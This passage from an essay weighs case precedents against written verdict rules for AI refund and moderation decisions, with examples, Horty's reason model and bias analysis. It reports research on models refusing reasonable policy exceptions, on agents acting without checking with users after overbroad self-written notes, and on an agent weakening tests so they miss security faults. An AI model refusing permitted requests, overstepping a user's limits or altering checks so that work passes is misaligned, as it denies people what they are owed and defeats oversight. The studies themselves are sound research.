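Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for people who had never been a target and at about five for r/Coronavirus, but it was still rising at ten for r/Games. It was erratic with only one or three cases. The differences between neighbouring numbers of cases weren't significant, although the paper's abstract describes larger numbers as beneficial. No single number suited every group, so a marketplace would have to find its own by testing.

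### Binding and advisory precedents

A precedent is binding if the decision has to follow it and advisory if the person deciding may ignore it. In Case Law Grounding, precedents bind as a group. Suppose a clerk marks five past disputes as applying to the locker buyer, and four of them ended in refunds. The buyer gets a refund even if the clerk would have refused one. The clerk can only choose which disputes apply.

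To test whether this matters, Chen and Zhang asked participants to make their own decision after marking the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with guidelines. In r/AmItheAsshole, free decisions were significantly more accurate than decisions made with guidelines, by 20.0 points, while binding precedents did not significantly improve on guidelines.

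Binding seems to have helped in most groups, but the evidence is indirect because the reported tests compare each version with the guidelines, not the versions with each other. There is also no result for the language model, because the researchers couldn't fit all the precedents into one prompt.

The voting step has two weaknesses. If the clerk marks no case as applying, the closest retrieved case decides anyway, even though the clerk rejected it. A majority can also outvote the case that contains an exception. Suppose a new buyer promptly sent a video of a fault that the seller had disclosed. Only case 5 should count, but a careless clerk might also mark cases 1, 2 and 3, making the vote three to one for a refund. A written rule that includes the exception gives the right answer.

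*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes precedents bind even more strictly. Its system moderates posts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and no person or model judges which cases apply. The system retrieves 16 past cases from a library of 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as one vote if the new post meets that threshold. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer, which is a better way to handle an empty vote than Chen and Zhang's.

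In tests on posts about hostility between men and women, the system did better than prompting, fine-tuning and other retrieval methods. But a case that looks similar and has the wrong outcome can still pass the system's threshold and count towards the verdict. A separate model that extracts the most telling phrases from each post before the search is meant to prevent this, but it has to identify those phrases correctly.

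Lu and colleagues present easy policy changes as an advantage, since staff only have to relabel cases and can leave the models and prompts alone. Relabelling can still be a lot of work, as one policy change altered 10,000 labels in their test collection of 50,000 posts. The marketplace's change from 24 to 48 hours would take a one-sentence edit to a written rule, but with cases, staff would have to find and relabel every refusal of a video sent between those times.

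### Why the guidelines were at a disadvantage

Chen and Zhang's results don't show that whole cases are better than verdict rules, because the guidelines they tested were written in advance rather than distilled from the cases used in the other condition. The Reddit guidelines were the communities' published rules, and the toxicity guidelines were the original raters' instructions, turned into one list for both groups. The toxicity precedents contained each group's own ratings, so unlike the shared list, they could show where that group drew the line between a 2 and a 3. A rule written from those ratings might have closed much of the gap.

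The model also answered a separate prompt about each of the 15 cases, with ordinary code counting the votes, but answered only one prompt when given guidelines. Some of the gain may come from prompting the model more times.

Another comparison found almost no difference. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models either the written policy of the social network Bluesky or about a hundred of its past moderation decisions. On randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Only 27 of these 1,000 posts were unsafe, so the scores are imprecise. Using the examples cost 2.7 times as much as using the policy with Gemini 3.5, and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6.

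Surprisingly, typical examples of each violation worked better than the examples most similar to the new post, which made models flag too many posts. This may be because the models were given ten similar posts for each kind of violation but only ten safe posts in total, so even a harmless post came with many violations that resembled it. Chen and Zhang, by contrast, retrieved the nearest cases regardless of their outcome.

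*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) came closer to separating the effects. It tested models that read text and return a choice or a probability without writing an answer. The models had to choose which rule a comment broke, if any. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers for the better model, Jev.

| Guidance | Answer options | Six Reddit communities | Wider Reddit test | Facebook hate-speech policy |
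|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | All rules | 52.7 | 48.4 | 29.4 |
| Rules and precedents | All rules | 65.1 | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| Precedents | Rules in retrieved cases | 72.5 | 58.3 | 50.9 |
| Rules and precedents | Rules in retrieved cases | 71.1 | 58.2 | 50.8 |

With all the rules as options, adding five precedents raised Jev's accuracy by 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points. With the shorter list, adding the text of the rules to the precedents changed almost nothing. For Jev, the precedents evidently contained most of the useful information in the rules. The weaker model, Laya, gained much less from precedents and got slightly worse in the six communities.

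The shorter list of answer options makes the task easier, so the first and third rows don't show a clear win for precedents over rules. On the wider Reddit test, half the comments broke no rule, and Jev with precedents alone did well mainly by clearing comments. It named the right rule for only 26.5% of the violations, compared with 43.9% when it had rules, precedents and all the options. A fair comparison should therefore use the same answer options throughout. The rules in these tests were also the platforms' own.

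### A fair comparison

To compare verdict rules with the cases they come from, the marketplace could use one archive of 1,000 decided disputes and give each method 2,000 tokens of the prompt. Suppose a dispute takes 400 tokens and a rule takes 50.

| Guidance | What fits in 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Whole cases | The 5 most similar disputes |
| Rules | 40 rules written from the archive |
| Both | 24 rules and 2 disputes |

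Every row should use the same model, answer options, number of prompts and way of reaching a decision. A fourth version with only the marketplace's policy would show whether any of this guidance helps.

The test shows how best to fill a limited prompt. It doesn't isolate what a case loses when someone turns it into a rule, because 40 rules can draw on hundreds of disputes, while the five cases cover only five. To isolate that loss, the marketplace should also write rules from just the five retrieved disputes and compare them with the disputes themselves. These rules can use the spare tokens for reasons and exceptions, but filler could distract the model.

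Every version should decide the same new disputes, including plenty of look-alike cases and some products that the archive doesn't cover. Suppose that in 1,000 disputes, the model is right only with rules 60 times and right only with whole cases 40 times. Rules then lead by 20 disputes, or two percentage points. The standard error of that lead is about √(60 + 40) = 10 disputes, so even with this many disputes, the lead is barely distinguishable from chance.

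No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested all these versions on disputes or moderation decisions. Honda and colleagues came closest. At about 2,000 tokens, their cheat sheet scored 90.0%, while eight examples retrieved from the same pool scored between 86.9% and 89.1%, depending on the search method. But the cheat-sheet prompt also contained two whole examples to show the format, and the tasks were puzzles with definite answers. The researchers had also chosen tasks where many examples helped.

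*Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 90 classification tasks, which are closer to verdicts. A small model received either the labelled examples themselves or an instruction that a model had written from them. The table shows the average F1 score in percent.

| Model and guidance | 5 examples | 20 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole examples | 34.7 | 40.6 | 43.0 |
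| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction | 31.6 | 34.3 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction from a trained writer | 38.8 | 43.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, whole examples | 36.3 | 43.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction | 36.9 | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction from a trained writer | 40.9 | 44.1 | 42.4 |

Without special training, the models mostly wrote instructions that worked less well than the examples themselves. Training the instruction writer reversed this for small numbers of examples, but with 100, the examples again worked better. By then the prompts differed greatly in length. For Llama, the examples took up 11,531 tokens and the trained writer's instruction 956. The instructions hardly grew as examples were added, so they probably left out much of what the later examples could have taught. Xiao and colleagues didn't test instructions and examples together.

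### Using rules and cases together

Some evidence supports combining cases with written rules. In *AdaMEM* (2026), an agent doing simulated household tasks retrieves records of past attempts and writes a short strategy from them before each action. It did worse with the raw records alone. Without the records, its strategies often rested on misunderstandings of what had happened. VERDICT also lost accuracy when Liao and colleagues removed its written rules and kept the precedents.

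*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a long list of safety rules with a few simple rules and some illustrative cases. The long list made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. One such request was about how to "eliminate jobs" at a company, where the word "eliminate" was enough to suggest harm. The simple rules with cases also led to fewer harmful answers than the long list, though the test shortened the rules and added cases at the same time.

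A sensible prompt for the marketplace would contain the rule, one dispute that supports it and the closest dispute with the opposite outcome. The rule states the exception, and the two disputes show the facts on either side of it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that keeping the supporting cases also lets people check a rule's assumptions when a new task differs from the old ones.

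Some standards may be hard to convey through either cases or written rules. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, had one model label texts by a concept and a second model write the rule behind the labels. They then checked whether that rule gave the same labels on new texts. Across about 1,200 concepts, the rules reproduced the labels well for local patterns, such as a joke ending in a surprise, but not for concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as a comedian's voice. Adding examples helped little, and the researchers' projections suggest that stronger models won't fix the problem.

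People agreed moderately or well on 76% of the concepts on which the models performed poorly. If the marketplace's staff agree on which listings mock a group of buyers but the model keeps missing them, even with both rules and cases in its prompt, the staff should keep handling those disputes.

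## When a rule reaches beyond the cases behind it

A rule can fit every past case and still go wrong on the next one. The marketplace's refund rule agrees with all five disputes, but it, or a slightly different draft of it, could overreach in four ways:

- The rule may lack an exception. A buyer drops a new kettle, films the leak and sends the video an hour after delivery. The rule grants a refund, because none of the five buyers had broken the item and nobody thought of an exception for it.
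- The cases may have shared a condition by accident. Suppose all three refunded buyers sent their videos through the marketplace's app, and the draft says "if a video arrives through the app within 24 hours". A model may then refuse a buyer who emailed the same video.
- A word may be vague. Suppose the listing in case 5 named the exact fault. Another seller writes only "used, sold as seen". A model that reads "disclosed the fault" broadly will refuse a refund for a leak that the seller never mentioned.
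- The cases may never have tested the threshold. The 30-hour complaint falls in the gap between 24 hours and 20 days, where there are no decisions at all.

The rule grants a refund *if* the buyer meets the condition, but in both the emailed video case and the 30-hour complaint, the model misreads this as *only if*. Refusing a refund when the condition isn't met is a separate claim that needs its own support. It would be safer to write two rules, one that grants refunds for videos within 24 hours and one that refuses complaints after 20 days or more, because anyone reading them would notice the gap between them.

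Accidental conditions, such as the punctual delivery in the damaged-goods rule, are hard to avoid when the cases are very similar. Blass and Forbus, in *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (2023), built programs that compare Illinois injury and trespass cases and keep the facts that most of the cases share. They hoped that court cases would be varied enough for irrelevant facts to drop out. A marketplace that groups its disputes by similarity removes much of that variety, so its rules are likely to contain more accidental conditions.

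### What a decision settles

The philosopher John Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, offered a precise account of how far a past decision reaches, known as the reason model. It describes each case by its factors. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) defines a factor as a typical pattern of facts that tends to favour one side. The refund disputes need three:

- *p1*: the buyer complained promptly and sent a video (favours the buyer)
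- *d1*: the seller filmed the item working before shipping (favours the seller)
- *d2*: the seller disclosed the fault before the sale (favours the seller)

A decision rests on a reason, which is one or more of the factors that favor the winner. The decision shows that this reason outweighs all the opposing factors in that case. A new decision is permitted if it doesn't reverse a priority that an earlier decision established.

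In case 3 the buyer won although the seller had filmed the item working. For case 5, suppose the buyer also sent a video promptly.

| Facts | Winner | Reason | Priority established |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p1*, *d1* | Buyer | *p1* | *d1* < *p1* |
| *p1*, *d2* | Seller | *d2* | *p1* < *d2* |

A new dispute has all three factors, {*p1*, *d1*, *d2*}. If the buyer won, the reason could only be *p1*, and the decision would imply *d2* < *p1*. Case 5 established the opposite, so the seller must win. The seller's win must also rest at least partly on *d2*, because a win based on *d1* alone would contradict case 3.

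Another dispute has the factors {*p1*, *d1*, *d3*}. The new factor, *d3*, is that the buyer tried to repair the item before complaining. A win for the buyer would establish *d3* < *p1*, and a win for the seller because of *d3* would establish *p1* < *d3*. Neither priority reverses an earlier one, so the staff may decide either way.

The bare rule "*p1*, so the buyer wins" grants a refund in both disputes. In the first, this contradicts case 5. In the second, a refund is allowed, but the rule treats the question as settled even though nobody has decided whether an attempted repair matters. Adding the exception for disclosed faults corrects only the first mistake.

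If the staff decide for the seller because of the attempted repair, they distinguish case 3. Its outcome stands, but the rule behind it gains an exception. They must then also decide against the next buyer who sends a prompt video after an attempted repair, unless there is another reason to decide for that buyer. They can't distinguish case 3 by pointing to the seller's video, because the decision in case 3 already took one into account.

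The stated reason for a decision can determine how far it reaches. *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2026) describes a simpler test, which Horty also studied, where a precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the earlier winner in every respect. Suppose a buyer with a prompt video and ten years as a loyal customer won against a seller who also had a video. A new customer with the same video evidence has a weaker case because they lack that history, so the simpler test leaves their case open. Under the reason model, the new customer must win if the staff gave the prompt video alone as their reason. If the marketplace recorded only "refund", nobody can tell how far the decision reaches.

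Factors are either present or absent, so they don't capture the difference between 30 hours and 20 days. Some researchers therefore use dimensions, which are like factors but have a value, such as how soon a complaint was made. A complaint made sooner than a successful one is at least as strong, and one made later than a failed one is at least as weak. The 30-hour complaint fits neither case, so the precedents don't decide it.

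### Do precedents create rules at all?

Horty's model still contains a rule, "*p1*, so the buyer wins", but the rule is defeasible, meaning that a stronger reason overrides it. Legal philosophers disagree about whether a precedent creates any rule. For the marketplace, the question is whether the rule store or the past cases should prevail when they conflict.

The blog post *Rules and Precedents* (2024) quotes a 2005 passage in which Grant Lamond argues that assuming precedents create rules distorts the nature of precedent. The best evidence for this view is distinguishing, in which a lower court declines to follow a higher court's precedent because of a new fact, even though it has no power to change a binding rule. If case 3 had created the rule "*p1*, so the buyer wins", a court that refused a refund because of an attempted repair would break that rule. Yet lawyers would say the court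 had followed the law. Lamond argues instead that later courts must treat the earlier case as correctly decided on its own facts, and then weigh the facts of the new one.

Frederick Schauer and Emily Sherwin defend rules. Their best argument is that any two disputes differ somehow, so someone who dislikes a precedent can always find a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the question of when two cases count as "the same" among the main problems of precedent. A rule settles this by specifying which facts matter. It also constrains people who would rather weigh everything afresh. On this view, a court that distinguishes a precedent is amending the rule and should admit it. The rule will sometimes give a bad answer, which its defenders accept for the sake of predictability.

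Horty's model partly supports both sides. The dispute with the disclosed fault shows that precedents can compel a decision without a rigid rule, and the dispute with the attempted repair shows that they leave some freedom. But defenders of rules have a good reply, which is that this freedom depends on what counts as a factor, and the model doesn't settle that. No precedent binds anyone if a clerk may treat the colour of the kettle as *d3*.

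For an automated system, Horty's account still seems the most useful of the three, because it separates the disputes that precedents settle from those they leave open. It works only if the marketplace keeps an agreed list of factors and lets a manager, rather than the model deciding the dispute, add to it. This brings back some of the rigidity of rules, but only in limiting which factors can count.

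### Finding the factors

Many disputes depend on a question that comes before the verdict, such as whether the complaint was prompt. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026) builds on work by Canavotto, Horty and others that arranges factors in a hierarchy. Base factors are plain facts that support or oppose intermediate factors, such as "prompt", which in turn support one side or the other. The judge settles the lower questions first and gives a reason for each answer. Each reason sets a priority that can bind later cases.

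Suppose a neighbour held a parcel for two days, and the buyer complained an hour after collecting it. Staff found the complaint prompt because the buyer acted quickly after collection, despite the two days since delivery. The buyer still lost because the seller had disclosed the fault. A hierarchy records more than the seller's win, because it also establishes that quick action after collection outweighs the time since delivery when deciding whether a complaint is prompt. If the locker buyer sent the video within an hour of collecting the parcel, that earlier finding makes the complaint prompt, even though the earlier buyer lost. With nothing on the seller's side, the locker buyer then wins.

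The extension has a drawback because, as Di Florio and colleagues note, a new case comes only with its base factors. The precedents can show that the buyer must win if the complaint was prompt, but someone first has to decide whether it was.

Real records also violate two of the model's usual assumptions, which Rotolo and colleagues call unrealistic: that past decisions never conflict, and that everyone knows which side each factor favours. For example, a seller's offer of a partial refund might favour the seller as a sign of good faith, or the buyer as an admission that the item was faulty. Researchers have extended the model to handle both problems, but a person would still have to check the results.

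As with the logic programs for Italian law, someone first has to turn each case into formal facts, and a language model doing this will make mistakes. If it overlooks the disclosed fault in {*p1*, *d1*, *d2*}, the dispute looks exactly like case 3, and the precedents then require a refund. If it wrongly reports an attempted repair, a settled dispute becomes an open one. If a dispute depends on six factors and the model judges each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all six right in only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of disputes.

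The model also can't report a factor that isn't on the list. According to Blass and Forbus, research of this kind has relied on people to list the possible factors, which software can then find in case descriptions. If nobody has listed "parcel held in a locker", the dispute will look like an ordinary late complaint, so the prompt should also ask for any important fact that no listed factor covers.

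### Models that refuse sensible exceptions

A person might grant the refund anyway because the 30-hour complaint was just outside the limit, but language models have tended not to. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 13 models and 303 people in the United States ten short scenarios, each with a policy and a request that violated it. Each scenario had six versions, which differed in the size of the violation.

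In one scenario, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, but a customer's shirt arrived torn. While 72.7% of people would have processed the return, most of the models' answers were refusals. OpenAI's o1 reasoned that the shirt wasn't in its original condition. In another scenario, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and sets a $10 limit, but the flour costs $10.01. The models usually declined to buy it, though 92.3% of people would have.

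People also responded to the size of the violation: 90.6% refused to deliver to an address 15 miles outside the delivery area, but 59.6% agreed when the address was only 0.01 miles outside. The models mostly refused at every distance. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible, did so in 48.

DiSorbo and colleagues sent some models the same question up to 1,000 times. For most models, they used a setting that makes the answer nearly identical each time, so the repetitions add little evidence and the significance tests probably overstate the strength of the results. The pattern across so many scenarios is still convincing for these models, though the newest date from 2025.

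The researchers then tried to make the models more flexible. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's refusal rate and people's. The tests covered somewhat different sets of scenarios.

| Model and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 45.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o, trained on yes-or-no answers | 42.6 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o, trained on 50 explained answers per scenario | 42.6 | 15.9 |
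| Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on yes-or-no answers | 37.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on explained answers | 37.4 | 21.9 |

Prompting for ethical reasoning mostly failed. When told to reason about virtues, GPT-4o argued that buying the flour would be a small breach of integrity. Training worked much better and carried over to new scenarios. Explanations helped GPT-4o far more than bare answers did, but Gemini did slightly better without explanations.

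The comparison is with ordinary people's judgement, which isn't always the right standard. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professional adjudicators may be stricter. A marketplace that granted every near miss would also soon have a 48-hour limit in practice.

### Notes that outgrow the instruction behind them

Models can also apply a rule where it was never meant to apply. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write notes for their own later use. During a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent then wrote a note. One note recorded that the user does not want to be asked before actions such as deletions. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average on a five-level scale.

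In new sessions, the agents then faced simulated situations with much higher stakes, where something in the files gave them a reason to check with the user first. The table shows how often, in percent, they went ahead without asking in everyday-life scenarios.

| Model | No memory | Full transcript of the chore | The model's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 34 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 23 | 58 |
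| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 14 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Liang and colleagues separate two causes. Let *H* be the original interaction and *m* the note, and write sc(·) for the situations each one covers. The agent overgeneralises in writing if the note covers situations that the interaction doesn't justify:

sc(*m*) \ sc(*H*) ≠ ∅

A model overgeneralises in reading if it acts on a note in a situation outside the note's stated scope. A transcript adds nothing to the original interaction, so the unsafe actions in the transcript column must come from errors in reading. For verdict rules, writing "refund prompt complaints" on the basis of three video cases would be an error in writing, while applying a correctly worded rule about faulty goods to a lost parcel would be an error in reading.

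Another of their experiments comes closer to a verdict rule. Agents repaired ten small programs in which the code was right and an outdated test was wrong, so updating the test was correct every time. They then received 50 similar-looking cases in which the test was right and the code had a security or data-protection fault. In 82% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 5, using its own notes from the ten repairs, changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. The rate was 3% with no memory and 1% with full transcripts. Ten cases with the same outcome had produced a rule with no limit on when it applied, much as three refunds can produce the rule "refund everyone".

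Every new task in the experiments fell outside the scope of the notes by design, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Also, the notes came from users' instructions and repairs rather than from decided disputes.

In both these failures and the refusals over flour, the model applies a rule as worded in a situation where the reason for the rule is weak or absent. The result looks strict if the rule forbids something and reckless if it permits something. Telling a model to be more flexible would therefore help with the refusals over flour but could make the unchecked payments worse.

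### Keeping rules within their limits

The simplest remedy is to store exceptions, which works for those that someone has already met. A stored exception would give the right answer when the seller disclosed the fault, but it can't help with the first attempted repair. Adding exceptions as separate items also limits the damage from rewriting. In the puzzle experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, accuracy was 43.2% when GPT-5.4 kept rewriting its lessons and 70.0% when it only added new ones without seeing the old ones.

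Links to the source cases let a person or a model see what the rule was based on. Overreach was less frequent with transcripts in most of the agent experiments, which suggests that these links reduce it. But even with transcripts, Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in about a third of the scenarios, and on tasks involving a batch of approved decisions, transcripts did as much harm as notes for some models.

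There is only weak evidence that stating a rule's scope keeps it from being applied too broadly. Notes that judges rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Liang and colleagues conclude that reading the notes isn't enough and that any remedy needs a test of behaviour. Where the scope is a number or a category, ordinary code can enforce it. The marketplace's program could compare the time of the complaint with the times in the supporting cases and send anything between 24 hours and 20 days to a person, regardless of the model's verdict.

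Some rules shouldn't be stored. A prompt in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) lets a model store at most one rule from an experience, and none unless the record links a specific choice to progress or to an error avoided. Marketplaces could copy the option to store no rule. They shouldn't copy the prompt's requirement that a rule stay useful without the names and values of its source, because a value such as "24 hours" may be essential to a verdict rule.

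The model also needs permission to decline a rule, though permission alone may do little. The agents in the memory experiments were told to check with the user when warranted, and had a tool for doing so where checking was the safe choice, but many still went ahead. DiSorbo and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no answers, so their results don't show whether the models would have referred the torn-shirt dispute to a manager. A stricter procedure would have the model list every difference between the new dispute and the supporting cases before it decides. Under the reason model, a difference justifies declining the rule only if it favours the other side and was not already judged too weak in a precedent, so the attempted repair qualifies but the seller's video doesn't.

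A stored rule with all four remedies might look like this:

> Refund the buyer if a video of the fault arrives within 24 hours of delivery (cases 1, 2 and 3), unless the seller disclosed the fault before the sale (case 5). A seller's video of the item working is not a reason to refuse (case 3). No past case covers videos sent between 24 hours and 20 days after delivery, or damage caused by the buyer. Send these disputes, and any with an important new fact, to a person.

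*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) points out that a system that applies remembered rules without being asked will also apply outdated or mistaken ones. Staff should be able to find and delete such rules easily.

The marketplace can use look-alike tests to check whether the model stays within a rule's limits, if it counts both how often the model decides disputes just outside the rule and how often it declines disputes the rule settles. The second count is needed because a model that passed every dispute to a person would never overreach, but it would leave staff to decide every dispute themselves.

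## How errors and bias in past decisions pass to new ones

A verdict rule that goes no further than the cases behind it can still do harm if people decided those cases badly. For example, rule induction can turn the observation "judges give men harsher sentences than women for comparable offences" into the instruction "give men harsher sentences". This can happen without anyone choosing it, even though the observation doesn't justify the instruction.

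Fan and colleagues give this pattern as an example of an implicit rule, one that courts follow though no statute states it. Every rule in their format must permit, require or forbid something, so a finding from criminology takes the same form as the sentence reduction for surrender, and someone could paste it straight into a prompt. The judgments still mention gender, so they contain the facts needed for a model to write such a rule. The researchers warn that models trained on the judgments may reflect or amplify historical biases, and they released the data for research only.

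The majority test doesn't catch a widespread bias, because the bias occurs in most of the cases. The scoring doesn't catch it either, because a model gets the same credit for finding the gender rule as for finding the surrender rule. Equal credit is reasonable in a study of what courts do, but a marketplace that wants to use the rules to make decisions also needs a person to check whether each fact in a rule's condition ought to matter.

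### Deleting the attribute

Deleting gender, nationality and similar attributes from the files before a model reads them is the obvious precaution, but other details, called proxies, may still reveal those attributes, at least roughly.

Suppose 1,000 buyers had valid claims, 200 of them foreign and 800 local. Staff wrongly refused 40% of the foreign buyers and 10% of the local ones. The marketplace deletes the buyers' nationality but keeps their complaints, which 80% of the foreign buyers and 5% of the local ones wrote using machine translation.

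| Complaint | Valid claims | Wrongly refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated | 200 | 68 | 34% |
| Not translated | 800 | 92 | 11.5% |

A model reading these files would find that translated complaints fail three times as often. It might write "Ask for more proof if the complaint is machine-translated", perhaps adding that translated text is hard to verify. The rule doesn't mention nationality, but it demands more proof from most foreign buyers and hardly any local ones. Deleting nationality from the files has also made this bias harder to find, because nobody can compare the two groups.

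### Models that match the judges share their biases

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether models treat defendants differently because of facts that shouldn't matter. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender or the level of the court. This produced 177,100 versions covering 65 attributes. Sixteen models then set prison terms for these versions. The researchers left out combinations where the law makes the detail relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

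With randomness set to its minimum, 14 of 15 models showed more statistically significant effects than chance would explain. When gender made a difference, models were generally more lenient with women, and when household registration did, they tended to be harsher with people registered in rural areas. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges. Some models also reacted to attributes that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation, so court records can't be the only source of their bias.

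Court level was among the attributes with the most bias. Higher courts generally hear more serious cases, so a model may have learned to associate them with long sentences and applied that association even when the facts were identical.

Models whose sentences came closer to the real ones were also more biased. Hu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that models which learn the patterns in judgments also learn the unfair ones. But the correlation comes from a few models, mostly small or mid-sized, whose sentences were off by about 65 months on average. The models also received no precedents or induced rules. Still, a marketplace that tunes its system to agree more closely with past decisions should check whether the gap between groups also grows.

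### Three wrong outcomes and a Steam refund

A record of past decisions contains mistakes even when it is unbiased. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how such mistakes affect new decisions. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Apple's warranty, eBay's money-back guarantee and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. One researcher wrote 310 borderline requests, and the team kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one, two or three of four attempts.

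For each request, the same researcher wrote six near-copies with one to five details changed. The policy required approval for three of them and refusal for the other three. DeepSeek decided the original request using a prompt that contained the policy and one of these sets of three, presented as past cases. The team could change the recorded outcomes of these cases and keep the facts, or swap the facts and leave out the outcomes.

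In one request, a customer asks Steam, an online games shop, to refund a survival game. The customer bought it nine days earlier and played for three hours, and an update has since removed the online co-operative mode that the shop had advertised. Under its policy, Steam promises refunds to customers who ask within 14 days of purchase and have played for less than two hours, and it decides other requests at its discretion.

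The three past cases contained the same complaint but had a stronger reason for refusal. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes for this game. Another had a cheating ban on the game, and the third had bought it 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours. DeepSeek decided the request six times in each condition:

- without past cases, it approved once
- with the three cases recorded as refusals, it never approved
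- with the same cases recorded as approvals, it approved every time
- with no outcomes recorded, it never approved

Three mistaken approvals in the record led the model to always grant a request that it had nearly always refused. In one of the cases where it granted the request, its stated reason mentioned "similar past cases".

### Outcomes and facts pull in opposite directions

The table shows how often, in percent, DeepSeek approved the 65 requests. Without past cases, it approved 55.1% of the time.

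| What the past facts call for | Recorded as refusals | No outcomes recorded | Recorded as approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 5.6 | 33.1 | 44.1 |
| Refusal | 28.7 | 59.2 | 73.6 |

Changing the recorded outcomes of the past cases from deny to approve raised approval of the new request by 38.5 points in the first row and 44.9 in the second, an average of 41.7. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no outcomes were recorded, approval of the new request was 26.2 points lower with past cases that deserved approval than with past cases that deserved refusal. The model may have been comparing the new request with the past cases, since a customer who played for three hours looks less deserving next to three customers who each played for less than two hours.

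Such a comparison could be legitimate if it reveals a real weakness in the request, but then it should mainly lower approval of requests that people would refuse. To test this, three human annotators judged 40 of the requests using only the policy. Approval fell by 24.6 points for requests they would approve and 23.3 points for those they would refuse, so the comparison also pushed the model away from right answers. But the two groups had only 19 and 20 requests, and the true difference between the two drops could be more than 20 points in either direction.

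The table also implies that wrong records affect new decisions more than correct ones do. Approval was 73.6% after three undeserved approvals and 5.6% after three undeserved refusals, a difference of 68 points. For correctly approved and correctly refused cases, the rates were 44.1% and 28.7%, a difference of only 15.4 points. The facts and the outcome of a wrong record shift approval in the same direction, while in a correct record their effects partly cancel.

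Yao and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with two other models and with 34 requests under six invented policies. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Effect | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, public policies | +41.7 | +32.7 | – |
| Facts, public policies | −26.2 | −21.0 | – |
| Outcomes, invented policies | +53.7 | +31.2 | +30.9 |

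Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the outcome effect on the invented policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points in a paired test. Part of this reduction may be due to a general increase in strictness, because reasoning also made the model much stricter when it saw no past cases.

### Less similar precedents and clearer requests

Near-copies of a new request are rarer in real archives than in this experiment, so the researchers also showed DeepSeek the near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The outcome effect fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The facts effect went from −29.0 to −22.3, a change that could easily be chance. A wrong outcome is therefore most dangerous to buyers whose disputes closely resemble the one that staff got wrong, and a search is also most likely to retrieve it for those disputes.

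On clearer requests, the outcome effect mostly disappeared. It was 4.0 points, narrowly missing significance, across 72 requests outside the original selection, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always refused. On requests that the model always refused in this test, the effect was −0.3 points. Another 24 cases needed only one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. DeepSeek got 79.9% of these right without precedents, 93.8% with correctly decided precedents and 81.2% with wrongly decided ones, but the difference between correct and wrong precedents wasn't significant.

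These results don't show that clear cases are safe. The precedents for the 72 requests came from other requests, and such precedents had only a small effect on close calls too. GPT-5.6 Luna's precedents were near-copies of the requests, and its outcome effect was 27.2 points even on the 45 requests that it had decided the same way six times out of six without precedents. A nearly identical past case with the wrong outcome may well change a decision that the model otherwise makes the same way every time.

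### Deciding the stored cases again

If wrong outcomes in past cases cause new errors, a system could check each case before using it. In the test by Yao and colleagues, a model called the verifier decided each retrieved case from its facts, without seeing the recorded outcome. DeepSeek then saw the verifier's decision instead of the recorded one.

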